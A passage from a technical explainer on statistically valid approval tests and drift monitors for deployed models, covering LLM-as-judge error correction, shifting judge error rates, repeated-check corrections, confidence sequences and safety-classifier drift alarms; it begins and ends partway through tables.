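| 25% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70% | 66% | 0.30 | 0.34 | +0.04 |

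The judge's error rates are the same in every row, but δ rises from −0.08 to +0.04 as the model gets worse. The judge underestimates the accuracy of good models and overestimates that of bad ones, much as the suitability filter's estimator became more optimistic on harder satellite images. In general

δ = (1 − TPR + FPR) × R − FPR

so δ depends on the failure rate, which is the quantity the decision-maker is trying to find out.

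A real change in the failure rate shows up at only TPR − FPR = 0.8 of its size. A model whose accuracy has dropped by five points appears to have dropped by four. For a test that compares source and target, the right adjusted tolerance is therefore a multiple of the original one:

m' = (TPR − FPR) × m

With m = 0.04, this gives m' = 0.032 and a safety margin of 0.8 points. With m = 0.10, the margin is two points.

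Suppose a provider instead measures a margin on one population and reuses it on another. The model fails 10% of the time on the source and failed 70% of the time on a past user's data, so the measured margin is 0.04 − (−0.08) = 0.12. For a new user with m = 0.04, this margin gives m' = −0.08. Estimated accuracy would have to rise by eight points, which requires true accuracy to rise by ten, from 0.90 to 1.00, so only a perfect model could pass. If the past user's data had caused no drop in accuracy, the measured margin would be zero, and the test would tolerate a true loss of five points instead of four.

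Fixed limits have the same problem. When a model fails 10% of the time, the judge's flag rate is eight points too high. Someone who adds those eight points to a limit of 25% will accept any model that the judge flags up to 33% of the time, which allows a true failure rate of up to 28.75%.

### The test and its threshold

The null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at least the limit, L:

- Null hypothesis: R ≥ L.
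- Alternative: R < L.

As in the non-inferiority test, rejecting the null means approving the model. (Feng and colleagues write α for the limit and ζ for the significance level. Here α is still the significance level.)

People first label a small random sample of the model's answers. The judge marks the same answers, and comparing the two sets of labels gives estimates of the TPR and FPR. The analyst then converts the limit into the share of answers that the judge would flag if the model failed exactly L of the time:

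L' = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × L

Finally, the judge marks a large separate sample, and the analyst approves the model if the share flagged is below

c = L' − 1.645 × √( L'(1 − L') / N + L² × TPR(1 − TPR) / n₁ + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR) / n₀ )

Here N is the number of verdicts in the large sample, n₁ is the number of labelled answers that were wrong, and n₀ is the number that were correct. The factor 1.645 corresponds to α = 0.05. The first term under the root is the sampling noise in the verdicts. The other two terms are the noise in the estimated TPR and FPR, each weighted by how much that rate affects L'.

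Suppose that L is 25%, the estimated rates are 0.9 and 0.1, and there are 10,000 verdicts and 100 human labels, 25 of them for wrong answers. The converted limit is

L' = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30

and the three terms under the root are 0.000021, 0.000225 and 0.000675. Their sum has a square root of 0.0303, so c = 0.30 − 0.050 = 0.250. If the rates were known exactly, only the first term would remain and the threshold would be 0.292.

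With a threshold of 25.0%, a model has an even chance of approval if its true failure rate is about 19%. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, that figure would be about 24%. Collecting a million verdicts instead of 10,000 would raise the threshold by less than 0.1 percentage points, because noise from the 100 labels accounts for 98% of the variance. Using 400 labels in the same proportions would raise the threshold to 27.4%.

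### How far the guarantee goes

Leaving out the two label terms would repeat the mistake of the plug-in margin. The threshold would be 29.2%, but the real noise would still be 0.0303, so the test would approve a model exactly at the limit about 40% of the time, compared with about 5% when the terms are included.

In Theorem 5.1, Feng and colleagues bound the probability of a false approval by α plus terms that shrink as the square roots of N, n₁ and n₀ grow. They describe this as finite-sample control, but they give no constants for these terms, so the guarantee is a large-sample one. Their simulations do support it at realistic sample sizes.

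The proof also averages over the judge's verdicts on the labelled answers. A provider who reuses one set of estimates therefore repeats the same error in every decision, as with the plug-in margin. Estimated rates that are too high make false approvals more likely.

Like the normal bound on the calibration error, the formula can miss errors that don't occur in a small sample. If only ten of the labelled answers are wrong, a judge that really catches 80% of wrong answers has an 11% chance of catching all ten. When that happens, the variance term for the TPR is zero. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may fail when there are very few labels or failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bounds for such cases. They also warn against using the test's labels to choose the judge, because this raises the false approval rate.

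### Known rates, estimated rates and human labels alone

In their simulations, Feng and colleagues used a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. They compared their test with direct testing, which ignores the judge and counts failures among the human labels, and with a version of their own test that knows the judge's true rates. Their error formulas give these chances of approving a model that fails 15% of the time, well within the limit:

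| Judge (TPR, FPR) | Rates known | Rates estimated | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99% | 79% |
| 0.90, 0.10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 79% |
| 0.95, 0.50 | over 99.9% | 27% | 79% |

With known rates, even the worst of these judges is good enough, because 10,000 verdicts average out its mistakes. With estimated rates, a good judge helps a great deal, an average one hardly helps, and a poor one makes the test much worse than it would be without a judge. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern when they held the TPR at 0.95 and raised the FPR from 0.05 to 0.70 or more. False approvals stayed below 5% throughout, but the test rejected more good models as the FPR rose, and at an FPR of 0.50 it did no better than direct testing.

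They call the difference between the first two columns the oracle gap. A practitioner can narrow it by assuming a range for the rates, such as a TPR of at least 0.8. This helps most with fewer than 50 labels, but if the assumed range is wrong, the false approval rate can exceed 5%.

For large samples, they derive a condition under which using the judge beats direct testing:

(TPR − FPR)² > [ L² × TPR(1 − TPR) / R + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR) / (1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ]

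The condition is approximate. For the middle row of the table, the left side is 0.64 and the right side is 0.76, so the condition predicts that direct testing does better, but the more detailed formulas put the judge slightly ahead. The derivation uses a smaller variance for the direct test's threshold than the test itself does.

Under this condition, good models need good judges. In the approval problem with a limit of 14% and a model that fails 10% of the time, the right side is 1.02, so the judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 is not good enough. For a 90% chance of approving that model, a test using this judge would need about 870 human labels, compared with 480 for direct testing. Prediction-powered inference, which uses the labels to correct the judge's average verdict, would need about 300 with the best weight.

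This test needs so many labels because it uses them only to measure the judge. It ignores how many of the labelled answers were wrong, which is direct evidence about the failure rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the failure rate and the judge's rates together from all the data, restricting the judge's rates to a plausible interval taken from the labels. On two datasets that Feng and colleagues also used, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered methods. However, the method allows some bias to make the estimate more accurate, so it does not come with a limit on false approvals.

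### Results on real data

Feng and colleagues ran tests on three human-labeled text datasets. On Jigsaw (online comments) and Hate Speech Offensive (tweets), the models under test were small classifiers with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and a failure was a misclassified text. On SafeRLHF, the model was Alpaca-7B, which answers users' requests, and a failure was an unsafe answer. The judges had 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each combination, they drew new samples 1,000 times and tried limits from 1% to 99%.

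All the methods kept false approvals at about the intended 5%, but they differed in how often they rejected acceptable models. The judge-based test did considerably better than direct testing when the judge was reliable or when the classifier was weak. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still, especially with poor judges. The version with known rates did much better than all of them.

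Feng and colleagues also show individual runs in which the methods disagree. In one, the classifier misclassified 41% of tweets and the limit was 30%, so it should not have been approved. The labelled sample had only 25 tweets. The judge flagged all eight wrong classifications but also nine of the 17 correct ones, so the estimated rates were 1.00 and 0.53 and the converted limit was 67%. The judge flagged 44.7% of the large sample, which is below that limit, so the test approved the classifier. Direct testing did not, because eight failures out of 25 is above the 30% limit.

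In that run, the large sample showed that the estimates were wrong. A judge that flags 53% of correct answers and all wrong ones must flag at least 53% overall, but this one flagged only 44.7%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a failure rate of −17%. This impossible figure counts as strong evidence in the test that the classifier is good. An analyst can guard against this without extra labels by checking that the share flagged lies between the estimated FPR and TPR, allowing for sampling noise, and withholding approval if it does not.

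### If the judge's rates change with the population

In all these experiments, the labelled answers and the large sample came from the same dataset, so the judge's true rates were the same in both. A provider who labels answers on the source and applies the rates to the target has to assume that the judge's rates on wrong answers and on correct answers are the same in both places. If they are, the provider can reuse the labels even when the share of failures changes, because the formula works for any failure rate.

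Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how far the assumption fails. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, and the judges had to say whether the reasoning led to the right answer, without seeing the final choice. The table shows one judge, Mistral Large, assessing one model, Gemma 3 12B, in three subjects:

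| Subject | Wrong answers flagged (TPR) | Correct answers flagged (FPR) | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 51% | 11% | 74% | 78% |
| Biology | 35% | 25% | 77% | 70% |
| Law | 28% | 14% | 33% | 72% |

The judge put the model's accuracy at about the same level in biology and law, although its true accuracy was more than twice as high in biology. The judge flagged 27.7% of the law answers. Correcting that figure with the judge's rates from mathematics gives a failure rate of 41%, but the true rate was 67%. With enough mathematics labels, the test would approve this model under a failure limit of 50%. The simple check also misses the error, because 27.7% lies between the mathematics rates of 11% and 51%.

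The rates also depend on which model the judge is assessing. In biology, Mistral Large flagged only 1% of the correct answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 25% of those from Gemma 3. When Fiedler used the rates for Qwen to correct the results for Gemma 3, the estimated accuracy of Gemma 3 fell to 24%, which put it 33 points behind Qwen when it was really about five points ahead. Using the rates for Gemma 3 to correct the results for Qwen would cause a false approval. The judge flagged 17% of Qwen's answers, fewer than the 25% of correct answers that it flagged for Gemma 3, so the test would approve Qwen under a limit of 20%, although Qwen was wrong 28% of the time. An organisation that updates its deployed model but keeps the old rates risks the same kind of false approval.

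The size of the error follows from the formula for F. If the judge's rates on the target differ from the measured ones by ΔTPR and ΔFPR, the estimated failure rate is wrong by

[ R × ΔTPR + (1 − R) × ΔFPR ] / (TPR − FPR)

where the denominator uses the measured rates. A negative result means that the model looks better than it is. Suppose the judge with measured rates of 0.9 and 0.1 catches only 70% of wrong answers on the target, and the model fails 30% of the time, above the limit of 25%. The judge flags 28% of the answers, and the corrected failure rate is 22.5%. With 100 labels, the test would approve this model about 16% of the time, because the wide allowance for label noise hides part of the error. With very many labels from the source, it would approve it more than 99% of the time.

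A judge that raises fewer false alarms on the target causes the same problem. If the TPR stays at 0.9 but the FPR falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the judge again flags about 28% of the answers. The judge has become more accurate, but the threshold still allows for false alarms that no longer occur. When failures are rare, changes in the FPR matter most, since 1 − R is much larger than R. At a failure rate of 10%, a one-point change in the FPR has nine times the effect of a one-point change in the TPR. Shen and colleagues find the same ratio for their method, and prove that no amount of data removes the bias from wrong rates.

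Analysts often have to assume that a judge's error rates are constant across all the items it judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different peer reviewers are similar. It estimates the judge's error rates from 164 human-labeled pairs and applies them to 65,704 pairs in its correction. The paper lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

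Fiedler recommends estimating TPR − FPR separately for each model and reporting the difference between models with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing the rates, but sharing can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. In mathematics, the intervals included zero for both judges, yet the shared rates produced a clear difference of six to nine points between two models that were almost equal. The check also requires human labels for each model. For a new population, the provider would need labels from that population, which prediction-powered inference could use directly without assuming constant rates.

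A provider without such labels can still build in a margin for changes in the judge. The converted limit, L × TPR + (1 − L) × FPR, rises with both rates, so a cautious provider uses the lowest value of each that it considers possible. If past measurements put the TPR between 0.7 and 0.9 and the FPR between 0.02 and 0.1, a limit of 25% becomes 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 19%, compared with 30% at the highest rates. If the rates on the target turn out to be 0.9 and 0.1, only models that fail less than about 11% of the time are likely to pass, which is far stricter than the intended 25%.

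## Keeping approvals valid over repeated checks

A model that stays in use goes through many approval decisions, and α limits the chance of a false approval only for each decision separately. Suppose a provider tests a model every month at α = 0.05 with fresh samples, and the model's true loss is just past the tolerance. The chance that all twelve tests withhold approval is 0.95¹² = 0.54, so the chance of at least one false approval in the year is 46%.

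The 46% figure is the worst case. With the standard error of 0.003 from the running example, a model half a point past the limit has about a 0.6% chance of being approved at least once in the year. Reusing the same source test set every month also lowers the 46% figure, because the errors of the twelve tests then tend to be correlated. It falls to about 27% if the source and target samples are equally large.

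The harm from a false approval depends on what the approval permits. If each approval lasts only until the next check, the worst-case model is wrongly approved for an average of 0.6 months a year. If a single SUITABLE verdict allows the model to run indefinitely, a provider who keeps testing until it gets one will eventually approve almost any model near the limit.

### How a margin goes stale

In the running example, the provider measured a calibration error of five points on the target and set m' to −0.01. If the population then drifts and the estimator's error grows by half a point a month, the error reaches eight points after six months. A test with the old margin then allows a true loss of seven points instead of four. Almost every month, it will approve a model that has lost six points. Lowering α does not help, because every check uses the same wrong margin.

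Pouget and colleagues recommend regular recalibration for this reason. Their satellite image results suggest that an old margin is most likely to be too small when the model is getting worse. A provider who can justify a limit on the drift, such as half a point a month, can tighten m' by that amount for every month since the measurement. At that rate, six months uses up three points of a four-point tolerance, so the provider will still need a new labelled sample eventually.

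If the population has not changed since the measurement, one labelled sample can support many checks with only a small increase in the margin. The upper confidence bound on δ_target either holds for all of them or fails for all, so its error rate γ counts once, while α counts at every check. Over twelve checks, the probability of any false approval is at most γ + 12α. With γ = 0.04 and α = 0.01/12, the total is 5%. The unlabelled scores then have to clear the limit by 3.14 standard errors instead of 2.33, an increase of a quarter of a point in the running example.

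### Corrections for a series of tests

Pouget and colleagues briefly suggest some corrections, including the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for monitoring with new data at each check. The analyst sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most (i/K) × α, and approves the model for the i checks with the smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false approvals among all approvals at or below α, a limit that an ordinary test doesn't give.

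However, it does not limit the chance of at least one false approval. Suppose a model is clearly sound for nine months and just past the limit for the last three. The nine tiny p-values raise the significance levels for the other three months to between 4.2% and 5%, and the chance of at least one false approval in those months is about 12%.

Timing is a bigger problem, because the procedure needs all the p-values at once and a provider has to decide each month. Pouget and colleagues suggest counting the tests so far. If January's p-value is 0.04, the model passes, since there is only one test. If February's is 0.30, the levels become 0.025 and 0.05, neither p-value passes, and the analyst has to withdraw an approval that the model has already used for a month. If a model is just past the limit, a provider who acts on the newest result each month has about a 15% chance of falsely approving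 it at least once in a year.

The formula in their appendix also leaves out the sorting of the p-values. Someone who takes i to be the number of the month would test at 0.4% in January and 5% in December, and would have a 28% chance of a false approval over the year.

The Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of checks, is simpler and works in real time. Twelve tests at 0.05/12 = 0.42% keep the chance of any false positive over the year at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. A provider that will keep checking indefinitely can use levels that shrink fast enough to add up to 5%, such as 0.0304/k² at check k.

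Keeping approvals valid over repeated checks makes them harder to get, by an amount that depends on where the noise comes from. If the provider knows the calibration error, the required lead in the running example rises from 0.5 to 0.8 points. If the provider instead measures the error with 200 new labels each month, the chance of approving an undegraded model falls from 66% to 29%.

Pouget and colleagues also mention running the test on a rolling window of recent data, which smooths out short-term variation. Because successive windows share most of their cases, one month of data that is favorable by chance can produce several false approvals in a row.

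### Two looks at one growing sample

A different problem arises when a user gets an INCONCLUSIVE verdict and then adds more data. The hypothesis stays the same, and the second test includes the data from the first. Pouget and colleagues suggest two methods from clinical trials, O'Brien–Fleming and Pocock. O'Brien–Fleming requires strong evidence at early checks and less at later ones, while Pocock uses the same significance level at every check.

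The formulas they print do not match these methods. For O'Brien–Fleming with n planned looks, they set the level at look k to

α_k = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/(n − k + 1))

With two looks and α = 0.05, this gives thresholds of 0.0253 and 0.05. The last look alone uses the whole 5%, so any chance of approval at an earlier look pushes the total above 5%. The same expression appears in the Holm–Šidák procedure, where it applies to sorted p-values from different tests. The printed Pocock threshold is −α/n, which is negative, so no p-value could pass. Without the minus sign, it is the Bonferroni correction, which is safe but slightly too strict.

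The table compares the rules for two looks, the first taken after half the data is in. The standard levels and all the error rates are illustrative calculations, not results from their paper.

| Rule | Level at first look | Level at second look | False approval at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8.0% |
| O'Brien–Fleming as printed | 0.0253 | 0.05 | 6.3% |
| Pocock as printed, minus sign removed | 0.025 | 0.025 | 4.2% |
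| Standard O'Brien–Fleming | 0.0088 | 0.0467 | 5.0% |
| Standard Pocock | 0.0304 | 0.0304 | 5.0% |

If the source sample stays fixed while the target sample doubles, the two looks share more data than the calculation assumes, so the standard levels become slightly cautious. All of these rules require the analyst to choose the number of looks in advance.

### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one sample size, chosen beforehand. An analyst who recomputes it after every new case will eventually get an interval that excludes the true value. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The analyst can therefore check the interval as often as they like and stop at any time.

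The construction that Zhang and colleagues use, which Howard and colleagues published in 2021, resembles a betting game. Let each case have a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one. Let S be the sum of the observed losses minus their expected values, and let V be the sum of the squared differences between each loss and a prediction made from the earlier ones. For any fixed λ between 0 and 1, define

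W = exp(λS − ψV), where ψ = −ln(1 − λ) − λ

W starts at 1, and on average it never grows, like the money of a gambler whose bets are fair or worse. Such a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake. So, with probability at least 95%, W stays below 20 at every moment, which means that after t cases

average observed loss − average expected loss < (ln 20 / λ + ψV / λ) / t

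Subtracting the right-hand side from the observed average therefore gives a lower bound on the true average that holds at every t. The table shows how many percentage points to subtract when 14% of outputs are wrong:

| Labelled cases | Ordinary one-sided bound | Confidence sequence, λ = 0.2 | Confidence sequence, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 15.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

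A large λ works better early and a small one works better later. With any single λ, the allowance eventually stops shrinking. The published method averages W over many values of λ, so its allowance keeps shrinking.

### Monitoring with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, built a monitor on this idea. They wanted to ignore harmless shifts, so they track the model's average loss (its risk) instead of changes in the inputs. For right-or-wrong outputs, the risk is the failure rate. The procedure has three steps:

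- From labelled source data, compute an upper bound U₀ on the source failure rate R₀, which fails with probability at most α_source.
- After each new labelled case, compute a lower bound L_t on the average failure rate since launch, from a confidence sequence that fails with probability at most α_target.
- Raise an alarm as soon as L_t > U₀ + m.

If both bounds hold, an alarm means that the average failure rate is at least L_t, which exceeds U₀ + m and therefore R₀ + m. A false alarm can happen only if at least one bound fails, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α_source + α_target, however long the monitor runs.

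The guarantee requires independent cases and a bounded loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the target population to drift from case to case, and labels may arrive late or in batches. An organisation can also set a fixed limit instead of comparing with the source, for example by raising an alarm when accuracy falls below 80%.

### Monitoring without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the labels with a second model that predicts the size of the deployed model's errors. They use the predictions only to flag cases as high-error. On labelled source data, they choose one threshold for the true error and one for the predicted error, so that few flagged cases have a low true error and as many high-error cases as possible are flagged. In deployment, they use a confidence sequence to track the share of cases flagged.

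Suppose that 10% of outputs on the source are wrong. The error estimator flags 12% of outputs, of which 9 points really are wrong and 3 points are correct, and it misses the remaining 1 point of wrong outputs. In any population,

share wrong = share flagged − share flagged but correct + share wrong but missed

If 20% of outputs are flagged in deployment, and still at most 3% are flagged but correct, then at least 17% are wrong. Amoukou and colleagues assume that, on average, these false flags make up no larger a share of all cases in production than on the source. If they had grown to 11% of outputs, the true failure rate could be as low as 9%, and the alarm would be false.

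Amoukou and colleagues tested the assumption on four tabular datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire. They trained random forests with parts of the data removed, then gradually put the missing cases back to imitate a shift. The error estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but the flags still worked well after the shift. On the source, fewer than 20% of flagged cases had a low error, and in production the figure was almost always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%. Between 40% and 90% of high-error cases were flagged. Amoukou and colleagues claim only that violations of the assumption are small in realistic settings, not that it always holds exactly.

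*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that keep updating themselves on unlabelled data after deployment. The accuracy of such models sometimes falls to near zero without any outward sign. The paper's monitor flags a case when the deployed model's highest class probability is low, so it needs no second model. After each update, it chooses a new cut-off by testing the updated model on the labelled source data.

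Their assumption is weaker, because false flags may exceed their source level by as much as the share of wrong outputs that the flags miss. In the example above, if missed wrong outputs make up 8% of all cases, false flags could rise to 11% and the failure rate would still be at least 17%. The probabilities don't have to be calibrated, as long as they rank wrong outputs below correct ones well enough. Schirmer and colleagues report reliable detection without false alarms across several datasets and adaptation methods. But nobody can check either assumption in deployment without labels, because both depend on which flagged outputs are correct.

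### Monitoring with a few labels

Zhang and colleagues avoid the assumption by collecting a few labels at every step. Their monitor estimates the failure rate with the prediction-powered estimator described earlier and computes a confidence sequence for its average since launch. The alarm rule is the same as in supervised monitoring, L_t > U₀ + m, but both bounds come from prediction-powered estimates. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is again at most α_source + α_target, however bad the predictions are.

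The analyst has to choose the weight on the predictions before seeing the current step's data, and Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the previous 60 steps.

The predictions also widen the range of a single step's estimate, from [0, 1] to [−1, 2] when they have full weight. The confidence sequence has to allow for this wider range, so the predictions speed up detection only if they reduce the variance enough to compensate.

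In the experiments, each step brought one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases, and the total probability of a false alarm was allowed to be as high as 25%, which is generous. The first task was classifying small photographs with gradually increasing noise, with a much larger network supplying the predicted labels. The average failure rate crossed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, the monitor using only labels did so at about step 800, and the label-free monitor of Schirmer and colleagues had raised none by the end of the run.

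The second task was question answering by a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B. From step 200, Zhang and colleagues added questions that a larger model had failed to answer. The average failure rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the predictions and 530 without them. Better predictions led to earlier alarms. The average alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, compared with 509 for a 3-billion-parameter model.

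Even the faster monitor was slow. After crossing the limit, the model processed about 2,600 more photographs, or 3,500 more questions, before the alarm went off. The predictions cut the delay from 200 steps to 160 for photographs and from 250 to 220 for questions.

### Why silence is not approval

All these monitors reverse the burden of proof used in non-inferiority testing. They limit false alarms but not how long a degraded model can run.

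Suppose the source failure rate is 10%, measured on 5,000 cases, and the tolerance is four points, so the limit is 14%. The upper bound on the source rate is about 10.7%, so the monitor raises an alarm only when the lower bound on the deployed model's failure rate exceeds 14.7%. If the model fails 17% of the time, a supervised monitor using the λ = 0.1 confidence sequence would typically need about 1,900 labelled cases to raise an alarm. If it fails 14.5% of the time, which is also over the limit, the monitor will probably never raise one, because the lower bound settles below 14.7%.

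Approval needs the bounds the other way round. Let U_k be an upper bound on the model's failure rate at check k, and let L₀ be a lower bound on the source failure rate. The rule is to approve only if

U_k ≤ L₀ + m

If a model is approved at check k and both bounds hold, its failure rate is at most U_k ≤ L₀ + m ≤ R₀ + m, so the approval is correct. If L₀ fails with probability at most α_source, and the probability that any check's upper bound fails is at most α_target, then the chance of ever making a false approval is at most α_source + α_target.

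The rule requires many labels. Suppose a provider wants at most a 5% chance of a false approval over twelve monthly checks and allocates 1% to the source bound and 4%/12 to each month. If the measured failure rate on the source test set is 10%, L₀ is about 9.0% and U_k has to be at most 13.0%. To have a 90% chance of approving an undegraded model in any given month, the provider needs about 1,600 new labels every month. A correctness estimator like the one in the running example would reduce this to about 1,300.

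A provider can run both rules on the same data and get an approval, an alarm, or neither. The organisation has to decide in advance whether the model keeps running in months with neither.

Label-free approval needs a different assumption from label-free alarms. In the earlier equation, the failure rate is at most the flagged share plus the share of outputs that are wrong but not flagged. If 12% of outputs are still flagged in deployment and the flags miss no more than the source's 1%, the failure rate is at most 13% and the model passes. But if the model makes confident mistakes on a new kind of input, the flags could miss 10% while the flagged share stays the same. The assumption behind the alarms would still hold and the monitor would raise no alarm, but the failure rate could be 19% or more.

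### Why an average since launch hides recent decline

The monitors above track the average failure rate since launch, the running risk. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time for a year and 20% from then on. After k more months, its average failure rate is

(12 × 10% + k × 20%) / (12 + k)

which exceeds the 14% limit only when k is greater than 8. Even with perfect knowledge of every output, the monitor would raise no alarm for eight months. A provider who applied the approval rule to the same average could go on approving the model for most of that time. In general, if a model runs well for n months and its failure rate then rises by d, the average crosses the limit after n × m / (d − m) further months, so the longer a model has done well, the later the alarm.

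The question-answering experiment shows the same effect on a small scale. The harder questions began at step 200, but the average crossed the limit only at step 280. That lag accounts for 80 of the 300 steps before the prediction-powered alarm. Zhang and colleagues say they aim to detect persistent degradation, and they cite other methods that track the risk at each moment.

One remedy, which Podkopaev and Ramdas describe, is to start a new monitor at every step and act on the first alarm from any of them. A monitor that started just after the decline doesn't include the earlier good months in its average. But with so many monitors, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the useful guarantee is about the average time between false alarms. For approvals, the simplest remedy is to use only cases from the current period, as in the monthly calculation above.

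### A correctness estimator for safety classifiers

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) combines a correctness estimator, a drift alarm and a repair procedure in one system. The deployed models are safety classifiers, which decide whether to let each pair of prompt and response through in a language-model application. A verdict counts as correct if it agrees with the written policy of the organisation using the classifier. In the experiments, another language model supplied the labels by applying that policy.

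The estimator is two small logistic regressions that take the classifier's internal state as input. One covers "safe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by letting something harmful through, and the other covers "unsafe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by blocking something harmless. When the estimated probability of a correct verdict falls below one half, the system reverses the verdict. Agreement with the policy rose for all three classifiers on both datasets. The Beaver classifier improved most, from 78.7% to 92.0% on one dataset. ECE on data like the training data was between 0.011 and 0.014.

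Sandoval and Topcu state that calibration to current traffic is only an assumption between refits, so the average score may not match the true share of correct verdicts. The alarm instead counts how often scores fall in certain ranges, compares the counts with rates from drift-free traffic, and sounds when they stay too high. A loss of accuracy that leaves the counts unchanged can go undetected.

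The alarm was tested on one classifier, Llama-Guard-3, with harmful material mixed in from ten categories that the estimator had not seen in training. The share of this material rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm sounded in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, about 7,300 items in. On clean traffic it sounded in 14 of 90 runs, within the allowed false-alarm rate of 30%. A standard comparison of score distributions also detected the drift in all 100 runs, slightly later (at a median share of 13.4%) and with no false alarms in the 90 clean runs. The drift was simulated, and the method requires access to the classifier's internals.

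After an alarm, the organisation labels 300 recent items, refits the estimator and tests it on another 300. It accepts the refit if recall, the share of harmful items caught, has fallen by at most five points from its level before the drift and the share of harmless items blocked has risen by at most five points. With up to four attempts, this procedure repaired 79 of 100 episodes.

The acceptance test repeats two mistakes described earlier. First, it compares observed rates with the tolerance without allowing for sampling error, although the standard error of recall on 300 items was three to seven points. A refit whose true recall is exactly five points too low therefore has about an even chance of passing. With a standard error of five points, a refit that is ten points too low would pass about 16% of the time. Second, it uses the same 300 items for all four attempts, so each failure gives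 the next refit another chance to pass by luck.

Sandoval and Topcu also ran several campaigns one after another on the same system, adding each repaired category to the reference traffic. Two later campaigns, one of them involving fraud, raised no alarm because the counts no longer stood out from a reference that already contained earlier attacks. With no alarm, there was no audit to produce labels, so Sandoval and Topcu could not confirm that the two campaigns were harmless.

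## Testing whether a safety margin prevents false approvals

Most of the error rates given so far for safety margins are calculated from assumptions about how scores and labels behave. Testing whether a margin works on real data requires applying it to populations whose labels are known and counting the false approvals. The main published experiments with the suitability filter evaluated the approval test this way, but without a margin.

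### What the suitability filter's experiments measured

Pouget and colleagues used three datasets from WILDS, a public collection in which the training and test data differ in realistic ways. The datasets contain the satellite images discussed earlier, online comments that mention different demographic groups, and microscope images of cells from different laboratory batches.

Most of the evidence came from the satellite images. Pouget and colleagues divided them into overlapping groups, or folds, with 16 from the source data and 30 from the shifted data. Each run used one fold as the user's data and others to fit the correctness estimator and to serve as the source test set. They made 9,660 runs with different combinations of folds for each of three models, or about 29,000 in total. That is an average of 210 runs per model for each of the 46 folds. The filter did not use the labels of the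 user's data, but the researchers had them and could check every verdict.

The evaluation set α to 0.05 and measured how often the verdict was right and how often the filter approved a model it should not have. The tolerance was zero, so any loss of accuracy made an approval false. The wrong verdicts clustered around the boundary, where the model was almost equally accurate on both populations. The filter approved no model that had lost more than three points of accuracy.

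All these runs set m' = m, so they tested the uncorrected filter and don't directly show whether a margin estimated from labels prevents false approvals. But a decision-maker who accepts a loss of three points could treat them as a trial of a fixed three-point margin, because the filter used a tolerance of zero. It never approved a model that had lost more than three points. That margin would also have rejected acceptable models, since with a tolerance of zero and an accurate estimator, the test approves a model that has lost nothing only 5% of the time.

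A tolerance of zero is also the easiest setting for an uncorrected estimator. Suppose the estimator registers only half of every drop, so a loss of five points looks like 2.5. With m = 0, the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE because the estimate has still fallen. With m = 0.04, the apparent loss is within the tolerance, so the test approves the model. It would approve models that had lost up to about eight points. An experiment with m = 0 cannot reveal this problem, so finding no false approvals beyond three points does not show that a filter allowing a four-point loss would be as reliable.

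The problem is probably real, because the filter's estimator became more optimistic as accuracy fell, much like the yes-or-no judge. False approvals were also more common when the estimator had not been calibrated on target data. This is evidence that target labels help, but it doesn't show how well a margin measured on a few hundred of them would work.

### Why source ECE does not predict false approvals

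Pouget and colleagues also ran the filter with one signal at a time instead of all twelve. On shifted data, the false approval rate was 0.812 for the spread of the logits, 0.446 for the mean logit and 0.011 for the largest probability. The largest probability produced few false approvals even though its ECE on the source was 0.116, which most people would consider poor calibration.

With a tolerance of zero, the filter approves a model only if the target estimate is significantly higher than the source estimate. A constant score, which carries no information, would lead to approval only about 5% of the time. The estimator based on the spread of the logits had a false approval rate of 0.812, which means it estimated a significant improvement in about four out of five runs where accuracy had fallen.

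Adding the same number to all 62 logits changes their mean but not the probabilities or the chosen class. A change in the images that raises all the logits can therefore raise an accuracy estimate based on the mean logit without making the model more accurate. The logistic regression cannot prevent this, because it is fitted only to how the signal relates to correctness on the source.

Two invented estimators show how source ECE can mislead. Both score the same model, whose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.70, and the standard error of the test is 0.003:

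| Estimator | Estimate on source | Estimate on target | Source ECE | δ_target − δ_source | Verdict with m = 0 |
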